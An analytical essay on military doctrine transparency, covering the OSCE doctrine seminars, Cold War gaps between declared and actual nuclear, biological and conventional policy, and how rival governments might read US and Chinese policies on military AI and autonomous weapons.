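The chief of the Soviet general staff also spoke, but the colonels concentrated on NATO's speakers. *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization* (Kipp, 1990) reports that the Pact had called its doctrine "strictly defensive" since 1987. Western generals judged that claim by the Pact's forces. General Richard Vincent of Britain welcomed recent reductions but said the remaining forces still exceeded any reasonable need for defence. Admiral Dieter Wellershoff of West Germany said the Pact could still launch a surprise conventional attack. The Pact's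 tank numbers may explain these judgments. By the colonels' own figures, Czechoslovakia had 200,000 troops and 4,585 tanks, while France had 290,000 troops in its land forces and 1,300 tanks.

After the seminar, several British MPs asked about its implications for defence. In Hansard's *Military Doctrines Seminar*, the minister Archie Hamilton called it an important and useful opportunity to exchange views and explore other nations' thinking. The colonels give more specific evidence that someone learned from it. They write that Czechoslovak officers had until recently received deliberately distorted information about Western strategy, and they offer the Vienna speeches to correct it. But by 1992 the Warsaw Pact no longer existed, so their readers had political reasons to be receptive.

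### From three weeks to two days

The Vienna Document of 1990, published by the OSCE, records that the participants found the first discussions encouraging enough to plan a second seminar for spring 1991. The third was not held until January 1998. According to the OSCE, about 350 representatives of 54 states attended, and chiefs of staff led more than 30 of the delegations. They discussed military reform and regional conflicts, and one delegation spoke of "an era of partnership". One participant proposed holding a seminar every three or four years.

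The fourth seminar took place in June 2001. At the fifth, in February 2006, the chairman mainly wanted to get a dialogue on military issues "started again", according to OSCE's *Seminar on Military Doctrine promotes transparency, openness* (2006). The organisation's secretary general wanted focused discussion instead of a series of national presentations. That probably made the meetings livelier, but it also gave listeners fewer official accounts to compare. OSCE's *High-level seminar on military doctrine* lists the contributions to the 2011 seminar, including a Finnish presentation on doctrine and new technologies and a statement by the commander of the US Army in Europe.

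The first seminar lasted three weeks, the third lasted three days, and those of 2006, 2016 and 2021 lasted two days each. Austria hosted additional seminars in 2017 and 2019, after its chief of staff asked in 2016 whether five years between seminars was too long.

In February 2021 the Russian defence ministry declined to send a high-level delegation to the eighth seminar, which met online. The ministry blamed the "unfriendly policies of the West", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Snubs European Security Panel in 30-Year First* (2021). Konstantin Gavrilov, who headed Russia's arms control delegation in Vienna, spoke instead. Journalist Stephanie Liechtenstein's *In Historical First, Russian High-Level Delegates Absent from OSCE Military Doctrine Seminar* (2021) describes his complaints about NATO flights, ships and battlegroups near Russia. Russia also objected that the seminars had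 strayed from doctrine into topics such as disinformation and AI. Ukraine used the same meeting to present its foreign intelligence service's assessment of external threats, primarily from Russia, according to the Ukrainian outlet Apostrophe (2021).

The OSCE says the seminar is held every five years, so the next would be due in 2026. No announcement or report of it seems to be readily available.

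### Whether the seminars changed anyone's mind

No one can isolate the effect of the three weeks of speeches in 1990, because too much else was happening at the time. According to *Redefined Soviet military doctrine in perspective*, the Stockholm agreement and the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles had already made Soviet forces more transparent, and Mikhail Gorbachev had announced unilateral troop cuts in December 1988. An assessment in the archive of the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media concluded that the cuts and restructuring would significantly degrade the Soviet ability to mount offensives. Communist governments were also falling across Eastern Europe. If Western generals felt safer in February 1990 than a year earlier, these changes were better reasons than anything Soviet officers had told them.

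Intelligence estimates written shortly before and after the seminar would be better evidence than a minister's polite remarks. Without such estimates, the 2016 seminar suggests what such a meeting achieves when there are no force cuts to support it. Its first moderator heard "two competing narratives", and delegations disagreed about who had caused the conflict in Ukraine. The discussion did little to bring the two sides together, though this is weak evidence against seminars because a war was in progress.

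Attendance is also a poor guide to intentions. Russia sent a general in 2016, two years after it seized Crimea, so an aggressive state might still attend. Its absence in 2021 came a year before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but it also fitted Moscow's stated grievances. Alexander Graef, a researcher in Hamburg whom Liechtenstein interviewed, called the absence a "carefully prepared political signal" within a general decline in relations. A government could reasonably have concluded from it that relations were getting worse, but could not have told what Russia planned.

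### The cyber measures and Miotto's proposal

The nearest precedent for a doctrine exchange about software is a set of sixteen voluntary cyber security measures that OSCE states adopted between 2013 and 2016. The measures include exchanging information on cyber doctrines, strategies and policies, and reporting vulnerabilities. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, calls them a successful model. He cites research that found even unfriendly states are likely to exchange doctrine and describe how they organise their cyber forces, but unlikely to let each other observe cyber exercises.

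He gives no figures for how many states submit doctrine or how much their submissions contain. Rivals agreed on a list of sixteen measures, but the sparse declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention are a reason not to assume that they then filled in the forms carefully.

Miotto argues that doctrine and planning exchanges suit military AI better than software inspections. A state will not want to show an adversary where its systems fail, and experts disagree about how to test such systems. He imagines a state that sends a drone with AI navigation to gather intelligence along its border. Its neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there and whether the state's military posture has changed. He therefore wants states to include information on AI weapons, research budgets and new doctrines in their planning exchanges, and to discuss these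 at military doctrine seminars. He also proposes that states demonstrate new AI-equipped vehicles without revealing the algorithms or training data.

The drone example is persuasive that neighbours want to know the reason for a deployment, but that is also the easiest thing to lie about. Demonstrations have a related weakness, because an armoured vehicle that finds its own route in front of foreign officers could receive targeting software the next month and look exactly the same. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, adds that opaque models can behave unexpectedly even when their developers have been open about their purpose. Even an honest statement of purpose may therefore mislead a rival about what a system will do.

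Miotto limits his claims, leaving out warships and nuclear command systems. He thinks states are unlikely to amend the Vienna Document soon, and he notes that current talks on military AI mostly involve like-minded countries. He also writes that negotiating such measures depends on trust, though the measures are meant to create that trust.

Russia's war on Ukraine is a harder test, because Russia had taken part in much of what Miotto recommends. In 2015 Dutch inspectors visited the part of Russia that borders Ukraine, and Russian inspectors visited Estonian forces. The following year Tretiyak told the seminar that Russia was trying to keep the conflict in Ukraine from becoming international. Miotto could fairly answer that confidence-building measures exist to prevent unintended wars, and this one was deliberate. But he also calls the Vienna Document's provisions "an effective means of assessing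 countries' intentions", and the Russian case does little to support that claim. The exchanges did help other states compare what Russia said with the military exercises it held. According to Middendorp, NATO responded by tripling the number of its war games.

The war also disrupted the meetings. In February 2023, delegates walked out of a Russian address at an OSCE meeting in Vienna, and Ukraine's delegation stayed in a nearby hotel (The Irish Times, *Russian address of Vienna security gathering prompts walkout and Ukrainian flag waving*, 2023).

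### A sample agenda for AI

An AI doctrine seminar could keep the 2016 format, with papers circulated three weeks ahead and short speeches. It would need more time for questions, and a deadline for written answers to any that speakers could not or would not answer in the room. It should probably meet every year, since participants in 2016 worried that published doctrines quickly become obsolete. China is not an OSCE state, so a seminar between China and the United States would need another forum, such as the two governments' AI dialogue.

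The table sets out an illustrative two-day programme, with one question for each session.

| Session | A question a rival could ask | What the rival could compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1: who decides | What rank of officer must approve an attack that AI recommends, and when may a unit skip the approval? | How units train and who staffs command posts in exercises |
| Day 1: plans and money | Which weapons in your five-year plan will use AI to choose targets, and which only to navigate? | Budgets, purchases and demonstrations |
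| Day 2: testing | Who can keep a system out of service after a failed test, and when did someone last do so? | Procurement delays and later accidents |
| Day 2: conduct near borders | What does a crewless vehicle do when it loses contact with its operator? | How such vehicles behave near the border |
| Day 2: incidents | If your drone crosses our border by mistake, whom do we call, and what can that person tell us? | An unannounced test call |

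The last two questions concern accidents that both sides want to avoid, so they are the most likely to get honest answers, but those answers reveal little about intentions. The question about plans and money could expose a lie, but perhaps only years later, when purchases failed to match the stated plans. That question also works badly for software that a ministry buys as a routine upgrade.

A government might refuse to answer the testing question because an honest answer would expose a weakness, so a rival should not infer much from a refusal. The question about approval is the most relevant to intentions, but an aggressive state could answer it as easily as a restrained one. If the question asks for the approving officer's rank and any exceptions, the answer is at least specific enough for foreign intelligence to check when the units next exercise.

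## Declared doctrine and actual war plans in the Cold War

When Germany reunified in 1990, its government inherited the East German army's classified papers. Researchers could then compare the Warsaw Pact's declarations about war with what its officers had practised. Governments seldom get to check a rival's statements so thoroughly, and when they do, it is usually too late for the answer to be useful to them.

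In a 1956 article for *Foreign Affairs*, Paul Nitze, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department, distinguished between a government's declaratory policy, the statements it makes for their political and psychological effect, and its action policy, the guidelines it actually expects to follow. Later writers on nuclear weapons usually call action policy "employment policy", and they look for it in target lists, orders and training. A difference between declaratory and employment policy doesn't prove that anyone lied. A government may announce a change that its army has barely begun to make, or its listeners may mistake a statement about budgets for one about targets.

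### The Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first

On 15 June 1982 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, read a UN session on disarmament a message from Leonid Brezhnev promising that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Moscow had said this before, but never as a public vow in an international forum, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley* (1982). The obligation took effect at once and did not depend on other states doing the same. But Brezhnev's text, *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* (1982), adds that Soviet policy would "continue to take into account how the other nuclear Powers act", which left him some room to change the policy.

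NATO governments had already rejected the idea of pledging not to use nuclear weapons first. The Warsaw Pact had more troops and tanks in Europe, so NATO's plans allowed it to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a conventional war. In April 1982, the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had said that such proposals would make Europe safe for conventional aggression, according to The Michigan Daily's *Brezhnev says Soviets will not use nukes* (1982). Harold Jacobson, a political scientist whom the newspaper consulted, expected Americans to see Brezhnev's pledge as "restraining to us, but not to them". His colleague David Singer thought it would matter if the Soviet Union redesigned its forces to match.

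In her *Speech to UN General Assembly*, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told the same session that promises about first use "can never be dependable amid the stresses of war". She preferred NATO's recent undertaking to use its weapons only in response to attack, although that was also a promise, and Moscow could check it no better than NATO could check the Soviet pledge. Agena (1982), an American writer, suggested to a member of the US delegation that Reagan offer to join the pledge if the Soviet Union halved its conventional forces in the Pact countries. Her condition would have removed the military advantage that made the promise easy for Moscow to make.

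### What the exercise papers prove

The East German archive held about 25,000 files that had escaped destruction. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) describes plans for an offensive through West Germany along five routes, with units assigned and nuclear targets chosen. In a 1980 exercise, commanders had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they chose to do so. The leading troops were then allotted 20 Scud missiles, 55 shorter-range rockets and 10 nuclear bombs. Nuclear operations seemed to drop out of the exercises in the mid-1980s but returned in 1988. In 1989, seven years after Brezhnev promised not to use nuclear weapons first, a staff exercise simulated 76 nuclear weapons landing on a single West German region, Schleswig-Holstein.

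Historians disagree about whether Warsaw Pact documents show that the Pact would have fired first. The Washington Examiner's *Combing the Cold War Archives* reports that Hans Rühle, a senior German defence official, and his son Michael, who worked at NATO, read later Czech documents as plans for a massive surprise attack. Heuser (1993), in *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s*, also found plans in the East German files for an offensive to reach the Channel within days. But plans to invade don't show that the Pact intended to use nuclear weapons first. In the exercise scripts, the Pact fired its nuclear weapons once it saw NATO preparing to fire.

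In a 1995 study based on interviews with former Soviet officers and weapons designers, the BDM Corporation, a Pentagon contractor, also distinguished a first strike, made without any sign that the enemy is about to use nuclear weapons, from pre-emption, which tries to hit an enemy already preparing to launch. BDM's analysts thought that people who saw a first-strike policy in the East German papers had confused the two. General Makhmut Gareev, who oversaw training on the Soviet general staff from 1974 to 1988, told BDM that the rules forbade exercises in which Soviet forces started a nuclear war. The study is available through Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

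Gareev was defending his own record, and armies commonly write exercises in which the other side starts the war, so the scripts are fairly weak evidence of Soviet restraint. They are also weak evidence of a plan to strike first, because exercises train troops for many contingencies, and Boll acknowledges that nobody has found papers on how Soviet leaders would have authorised nuclear use. He suggests that the Pact may have practised nuclear attacks partly to deter NATO from starting a conventional war.

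Soviet leaders may never have settled how they would respond to a limited American nuclear strike, so the archives may hold no answer. A BDM interviewer asked Vitalii Kataev, who had worked closely with the leadership on defence for eighteen years, what the inner circle would really have done. Kataev paused for a long time and said that he just didn't know.

### Whether the promise was sincere

Brezhnev's text makes no exception for pre-emption, so a Soviet nuclear strike on a NATO battery that was about to fire would still have been first use. American intelligence continued to expect strikes of this kind. CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) describes Soviet doctrine as having "a strong bias for preemption". CIA analysts thought Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt large-scale use by NATO or to prevent a general defeat, and the Pact's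 own theorists took only the pre-emptive case seriously.

The BDM interviews suggest that the politicians and the generals may have had different policies. Former officers said the decision not to use nuclear weapons first dated from the mid-1970s, and Burr and Savranskaya report that Brezhnev renounced pre-emption in 1980. But BDM concluded that the armed forces never completely gave up the option. The leadership could therefore have made its 1982 promise honestly, even if the promise was a poor guide to what the general staff was ready to do.

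Brezhnev's promise not to use nuclear weapons first also suited the war that Soviet planners hoped to fight. By the early 1980s the general staff thought that a war in Europe might stay conventional throughout, and that the Warsaw Pact's larger forces could win it. NATO would then have had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first. A West German officer could therefore believe the promise and still fear a Soviet invasion as much as before.

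Russia's military doctrine of November 1993 dropped the promise not to use nuclear weapons first. By then the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and the Russian army was in poor condition, so Moscow had the same reason NATO once had to keep the option of first use. The promise lasted about as long as the conventional superiority that had let Moscow do without that option. This timing fits Jacobson's reading better than the idea that the promise revealed a peaceful disposition.

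American analysts made a different mistake by taking warlike-sounding Soviet statements at face value. Soviet ideology held that socialism could survive and win a nuclear war, and a US intelligence estimate of December 1976 treated this as the actual doctrine, over the State Department's objections. But a Soviet study had found in 1968 that the country could not win such a war even by striking first. At a command exercise in 1972, officers told Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million people and destroy 85% of Soviet industry. According to a general who was there, Brezhnev trembled when asked to press a button for a practice launch, and wanted assurance that it was definitely an exercise.

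Some Western readers therefore doubted the promise of restraint but believed the boast. BDM concluded overall that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness. However, its interviewees had obvious reasons to present their old service as defensive, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely satisfied with the findings.

### Assured destruction and the American target list

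From the mid-1960s, Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, described American nuclear policy as "assured destruction". The United States would keep enough weapons to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker as a functioning society. In 1965 he defined this as killing a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroying about two-thirds of Soviet industry. By 1968 he had lowered the figures to between a fifth and a quarter of the population and half of industry.

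The American war plan consisted largely of attacks on military targets, although a Soviet reader could easily have concluded that the United States aimed its missiles at cities and would launch them only in retaliation. The first integrated plan, SIOP-62, listed 1,043 aiming points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union, and included an option to strike first if the United States had warning of an attack. According to Burr and Savranskaya, the history of the next plan, SIOP-63, defines a pre-emptive attack as a launch on "unequivocal strategic warning" of an impending attack. SIOP-63 shaped American targeting until the mid-1970s.

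The Pentagon's declared doctrine was more reassuring to a rival than its actual war plan. A state that does not attack is in no danger from a force that can only destroy cities in retaliation, but it has to worry about being hit first by a force aimed at its missile silos and bomber bases, because that force might be used to disarm it.

McNamara probably did not mean to deceive Moscow. He used assured destruction mainly to judge how many weapons to buy, at a time when the air force wanted more. His analysts calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would destroy about 76% of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy 77%. Those figures helped him refuse larger forces, but they had little bearing on where the air force aimed the weapons it already had. Much of the difference between the doctrine and the war plans became public in 1974, when a later defence secretary, James Schlesinger, announced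 more limited nuclear options and acknowledged that earlier plans had always covered military targets. The detailed histories came out decades later, and parts remain secret.

McNamara does not seem to have reassured Soviet officers. Almost all of those BDM interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. Some of their evidence came from satellite photographs. In tests between 1964 and 1966, Soviet engineers had set off explosives near missile silos and found that a nuclear blast at ground level could disable a missile up to a kilometre away. When they saw American silos close together and lightly covered, they assumed that the Americans had run similar tests and knew how vulnerable the silos were. They concluded that the missiles inside were meant to be fired first.

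American planners used a different standard. They wanted to see from space that an enemy missile was unusable, and they relied on air bursts, which were better at wrecking silo doors. The Soviet officers had genuine photographs, but they interpreted them by asking what their own engineers would have intended with such a design. In the 1980s, CIA analysts noticed the same habit in Warsaw Pact writings, which attributed Soviet doctrine and command arrangements to NATO.

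### The germ weapons programme behind a civilian front

In her 1982 speech Thatcher also said there was reason to doubt that every signatory was observing the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. She was right about the Soviet Union, which was breaking the convention while claiming to comply with it. Within about two years of signing, its leaders had created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons while also making vaccines and other medical products. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked alongside the defence ministry's laboratories.

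The first strong clue was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present the medical evidence. Some eminent Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible. In 1994, an investigation led by Meselson showed that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

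Doubters had another reason for caution, because part of the case against Moscow was weak, and this made the sound part easier to dismiss. Thatcher cited reports that toxins had been used in Asia. Washington blamed the Soviet Union and its allies for the best-known reported case, the "yellow rain" of Laos and Cambodia, but many scientists came to think that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

Proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described its work. British and American leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that was hard to explain as medical research, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris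 Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and that year Russia admitted in its declaration to other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention that offensive work had continued until March 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, defected a few months later and supplied much more detail.

The convention has no inspectors, but the 1991 visits suggest that inspections alone would not have shown whether a facility was meant for vaccines or weapons. A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so the visitors needed Pasechnik's account to understand what they saw.

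Moscow faced only modest consequences for some seventeen years of violations. Western governments kept Pasechnik's evidence largely private to protect Gorbachev and the arms treaties they were negotiating with him. Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British teams visit its military laboratories, but the arrangement broke down before any visit took place. As a result of the violations, governments still doubt Russian declarations about biology, including any that are true.

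### The "defensive" doctrine of 1987

In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact declared that its doctrine was defensive. *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker* (Streletz, 1987) summarised the text for East Germany's leader: the Pact would not take military action unless attacked, would not use nuclear weapons first and had no territorial claims. *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker* (Kessler, 1987) reports that the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, discussed the military consequences with his Pact colleagues that November. This private discussion suggests that the doctrine was not purely for show.

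Western officers saw no such consequences. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the USSR's "Defensive" Doctrine* warned that the practical, military side of Soviet doctrine still called for offensives once a war had begun. In the summer of 1988 NATO's commander, General John Galvin, told an audience that included Boll that the one change he had noticed in Pact exercises was a slight defensive pause before the advance into West Germany.

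On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the UN General Assembly that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 1991 without waiting for a treaty.

| Where | What Gorbachev said would go |
|---|---|
| All Soviet armed forces | 500,000 troops |
| European part of the Soviet Union and allied countries together | 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems, 800 combat aircraft |
| East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary (part of the totals above) | 50,000 troops, 5,000 tanks, including six tank divisions |

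He also promised to withdraw air assault troops and units equipped to cross rivers under fire. The divisions that stayed would lose many of their tanks.

The cuts announced for the three allied countries did most to make the doctrine believable, because they made the attack that NATO feared harder to launch. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, later said that Pact planners had wanted at least six times the opponent's strength to break through NATO's main line, and three times its strength for the lines behind. To attack with that advantage at short notice, the Soviet army needed tanks and bridging units already close to the border. Without them, it would have had to bring up reinforcements by rail for weeks, in view of satellites. Bridging units are also of limited use to an army that plans only to defend its own territory. A cut of 500,000 clerks and construction troops would have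 sounded just as impressive, but it would not have reassured the West German government because the forces needed for an attack would have stayed in place.

The first Soviet tanks left Hungary in April 1989 as foreign journalists watched. The last troops left Hungary and Czechoslovakia by mid-1991 and Germany in 1994. These later withdrawals are weaker evidence about Soviet doctrine than the 1989 one, because new governments in those countries had asked the troops to leave.

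As late as June 1990, Soviet and East German forces practised a simulated nuclear attack on NATO, according to Boll, who thinks the defensive doctrine was more an aim for the future than an immediate reform. The exercises showed little change after the speech, but Western governments had good reason to give the withdrawals more weight, because having fewer tanks in Central Europe limited what any Soviet leader could do. The hardliners who briefly seized power in Moscow in August 1991 could have repudiated the doctrine much faster than they could have sent six tank divisions back.

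### Who could see, and what the gap cost

The four cases differ most in what outsiders could watch while the gap lasted.

| Declaration | What a rival could observe | How long words and practice differed | What exposed or closed the gap | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet no first use, 1982 | Exercises and weapons, but not the orders for using them | Disputed; at most until 1993 | Archives and interviews after 1990 | Slight, since NATO had not believed it |
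| US assured destruction, mid-1960s | Silos and bombers, but not the target list | About ten years in public | Schlesinger's 1974 announcement, then declassification | Slight; Soviet officers already feared a first strike |
| Soviet compliance with the 1972 germ weapons ban | Buildings, and the effects of one accident | About 17 years | Defectors, then Yeltsin | Lasting distrust, but no formal penalty |
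| Warsaw Pact defensive doctrine, 1987 | Tank divisions, bridging units and exercises | About two years for the forces, three for exercises | Withdrawals that outsiders could watch | About 19 months of disbelief, then the forces given up |

Fear of being caught seems to have done little to keep these governments honest. Exposure came late, often after the responsible leaders had left office or the state had disappeared. Even in the germ weapons case, where a government signed a treaty and deliberately lied, it faced hardly any of the penalty needed to make a state's own commitments binding. The 1987 doctrine became credible because Gorbachev gave something up in advance.

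One lesson that applies fairly directly to AI is to check what a promise still allows a state to do. Brezhnev's promise not to use nuclear weapons first still allowed the conventional invasion that NATO feared. The Lima statement on nuclear launch likewise does not cover conventional war or cyber attacks.

Biopreparat is the closest parallel to an AI laboratory, since its equipment had a real civilian use and a visitor could not tell by looking at it what else it was used for. Defectors exposed the weapons work, and AI development also involves many civilian engineers who might disclose what they know. But a company engineer may know how the company trained a model without knowing how an army later configured it.

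Gorbachev's method is much harder to copy with AI. His tanks left by train, foreigners could count them, and bringing them back would have taken weeks. If a state announced that its armed drones would now wait for an officer's approval before firing, its operators could remove the approval step from the whole fleet with an update, then restore it before a visitor arrived. Even an honest government would struggle to show that it had changed anything, and its rival would know how quickly the government could reverse the change.

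It is still unclear whether Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, ever had a fully automatic trigger in service. General Andrian Danilevich told BDM that the Soviet Union had considered one, found it too dangerous and stopped work on it. Several other interviewees said that the trigger was in service, but that the leadership would switch it on only in a crisis. All of these men had worked in or close to the Soviet nuclear programme. If the second account is right, a Soviet declaration that humans controlled the launch of nuclear weapons would have been true outside a crisis, and an inspector who visited at such a time could have confirmed it.

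A state that wanted to imitate the 1988 cuts would have to make physical changes instead. It could take the weapons off its drones near a border, or build launchers that cannot fire until a crew member closes a circuit by hand. A rival could inspect these changes and would notice some attempts to reverse them. But, as with the constrained weapons that Patell and Guest propose, the rival would also need to know about any drones or launchers that had not been changed. In 1989, NATO had a good idea of how many Soviet tank divisions there were to withdraw.

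## National military AI policies as read by a rival government

A Chinese officer studying how the United States intends to use AI in war can read the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, follow the arguments about it in Congress and read an auditor's findings on ten AI projects. An American officer studying China has much less to read. China's diplomats have submitted papers to UN meetings, its government has issued a white paper, and its state media summarise what Xi Jinping tells foreign leaders. China does not seem to have published a counterpart to the American directive. Its armed forces may well have internal rules, but outsiders cannot compare them with what the diplomats say.

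### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force (Department of Defense, *DoDD 3000.09*, 2023).

The US directive on autonomous weapons requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials review most of these weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the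 review when the military need is urgent. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that no single level of judgement suits every weapon. On that view, a commander who decides when, where and why to use a weapon may already have exercised enough judgement.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also excludes mines, unarmed platforms and autonomous cyber capabilities, among other things. Michael Horowitz, who by 2023 was in charge of the policy at the Pentagon, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revised directive kept the ambiguous wording about human judgment and still allowed sales abroad, after which the United States would no longer have exclusive control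 of the weapons.

A rival can learn from the directive which officials must approve a weapon, but not whether they have ever refused one. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson would not comment on any particular system. A foreign analyst would also have learned little from the timing of the 2023 revision, which Horowitz attributed to a departmental rule that directives must be renewed, updated or cancelled every ten years.

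The State Department launched a separate Political Declaration on military AI in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. The declaration is not legally binding, but it commits endorsing states to test systems throughout their working lives, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control of every action critical to a decision on nuclear use, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

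### The American changes of 2026

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to make the Pentagon "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components, from front to back", as quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The strategy dealt mainly with speed of adoption and left Directive 3000.09 in place. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered it to review the directive annually after that. The deadline fell in early September, and no revised text seems to be publicly available. A policy reviewed every year is a poor basis for a rival's long-term plans, although frequent new texts would at least show the rival what had changed.

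The same memorandum rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes a framework, published with Biden's memorandum, that forbade agencies from using AI to remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. Washington may have kept the rule elsewhere, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contains a similar commitment and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. But a Chinese official checking American policy on the Lima promise would find that one of the documents behind it has been rescinded. NSPM-11 does not mention the Political Declaration.

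The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war.

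Pentagon officials describe the policy more reassuringly than the documents do. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one as saying that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such requirement. A Chinese analyst who compared the two could conclude that the official was lying. A more mundane explanation is that press officers, lawyers and doctrine writers use "in the loop" loosely and don't check each other's drafts.

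Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress, found in October 2026 that practice was uneven too. They surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about a 2021 memo on responsible AI. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo's tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most teams had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage. As of February, the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts in the office that helps teach these principles, and the GAO thought the rest were unlikely to be filled. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the tenets are in a memo, which lacks the force of a department instruction.

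Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 under a four-star officer. If Congress doesn't legislate in time, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This is consistent with the promises about human judgement, since a person may still choose an uncrewed drone's targets. But a Chinese planner would learn more about the next few years from the command's budget and exercises than from another statement of principle.

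### What China has declared

China's best-known text on autonomous weapons is a paper of April 2018 for UN talks in Geneva. It gives five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

- It carries enough of a payload to kill.
- It acts without human intervention or control throughout its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns by itself and extends its abilities beyond what humans expect.

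In 2022 China used these characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. "Acceptable" ones, by its description, may be highly autonomous, but humans always control them and can suspend them at any time.

China's December 2021 position paper on military AI calls on states, especially major powers, to use AI prudently and responsibly, keep weapons under human control and refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control takes much the same position. Neither document explains which officers must approve what, or how the armed forces test systems before using them.

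The Chinese foreign ministry can revise its position by writing another paper, but its papers do not bind Chinese generals the way a Pentagon directive binds American ones. The armed forces take orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, so a change of military policy might never appear in the diplomats' texts. American readers can see that the language in those texts has been stable since 2018, but they don't know whether military practice has changed.

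### One drone swarm under both policies

The American and Chinese texts are worded quite differently, but they can permit the same weapon, such as a swarm of 200 small armed drones. An officer picks an area and a time and launches the drones, which then search for vehicles that match a list and attack them without further human approval. The officer can recall the drones by radio, and their software does not change during the flight.

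| Chinese criterion | Does the swarm meet it? | What the American directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal payload | Yes | It covers lethal and non-lethal force alike |
| No human control during the whole task | No, since the officer can recall it | Senior review, because the drones choose their own targets |
| Impossible to stop | No | The weapon must keep to set limits of time and area, or else stop or consult its operator |
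| Kills whatever the target | No, since it follows a list | Users must obey the law of war |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No | New tests after significant changes to the software |

Readers generally take the Chinese definition of "unacceptable" to require all five characteristics. The swarm has only one, so it would not qualify under that reading. In the United States, senior officials would review it and could approve it on the grounds that the officer who chose the area, time and list had exercised an appropriate level of judgement.

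If the enemy jams the radio, nobody can recall or control the drones for the rest of the flight, so the swarm arguably meets three of the five Chinese criteria but fails the other two. It is also no longer "acceptable", because no human can suspend it. The Chinese papers do not explain what happens to a weapon that falls between the two classes.

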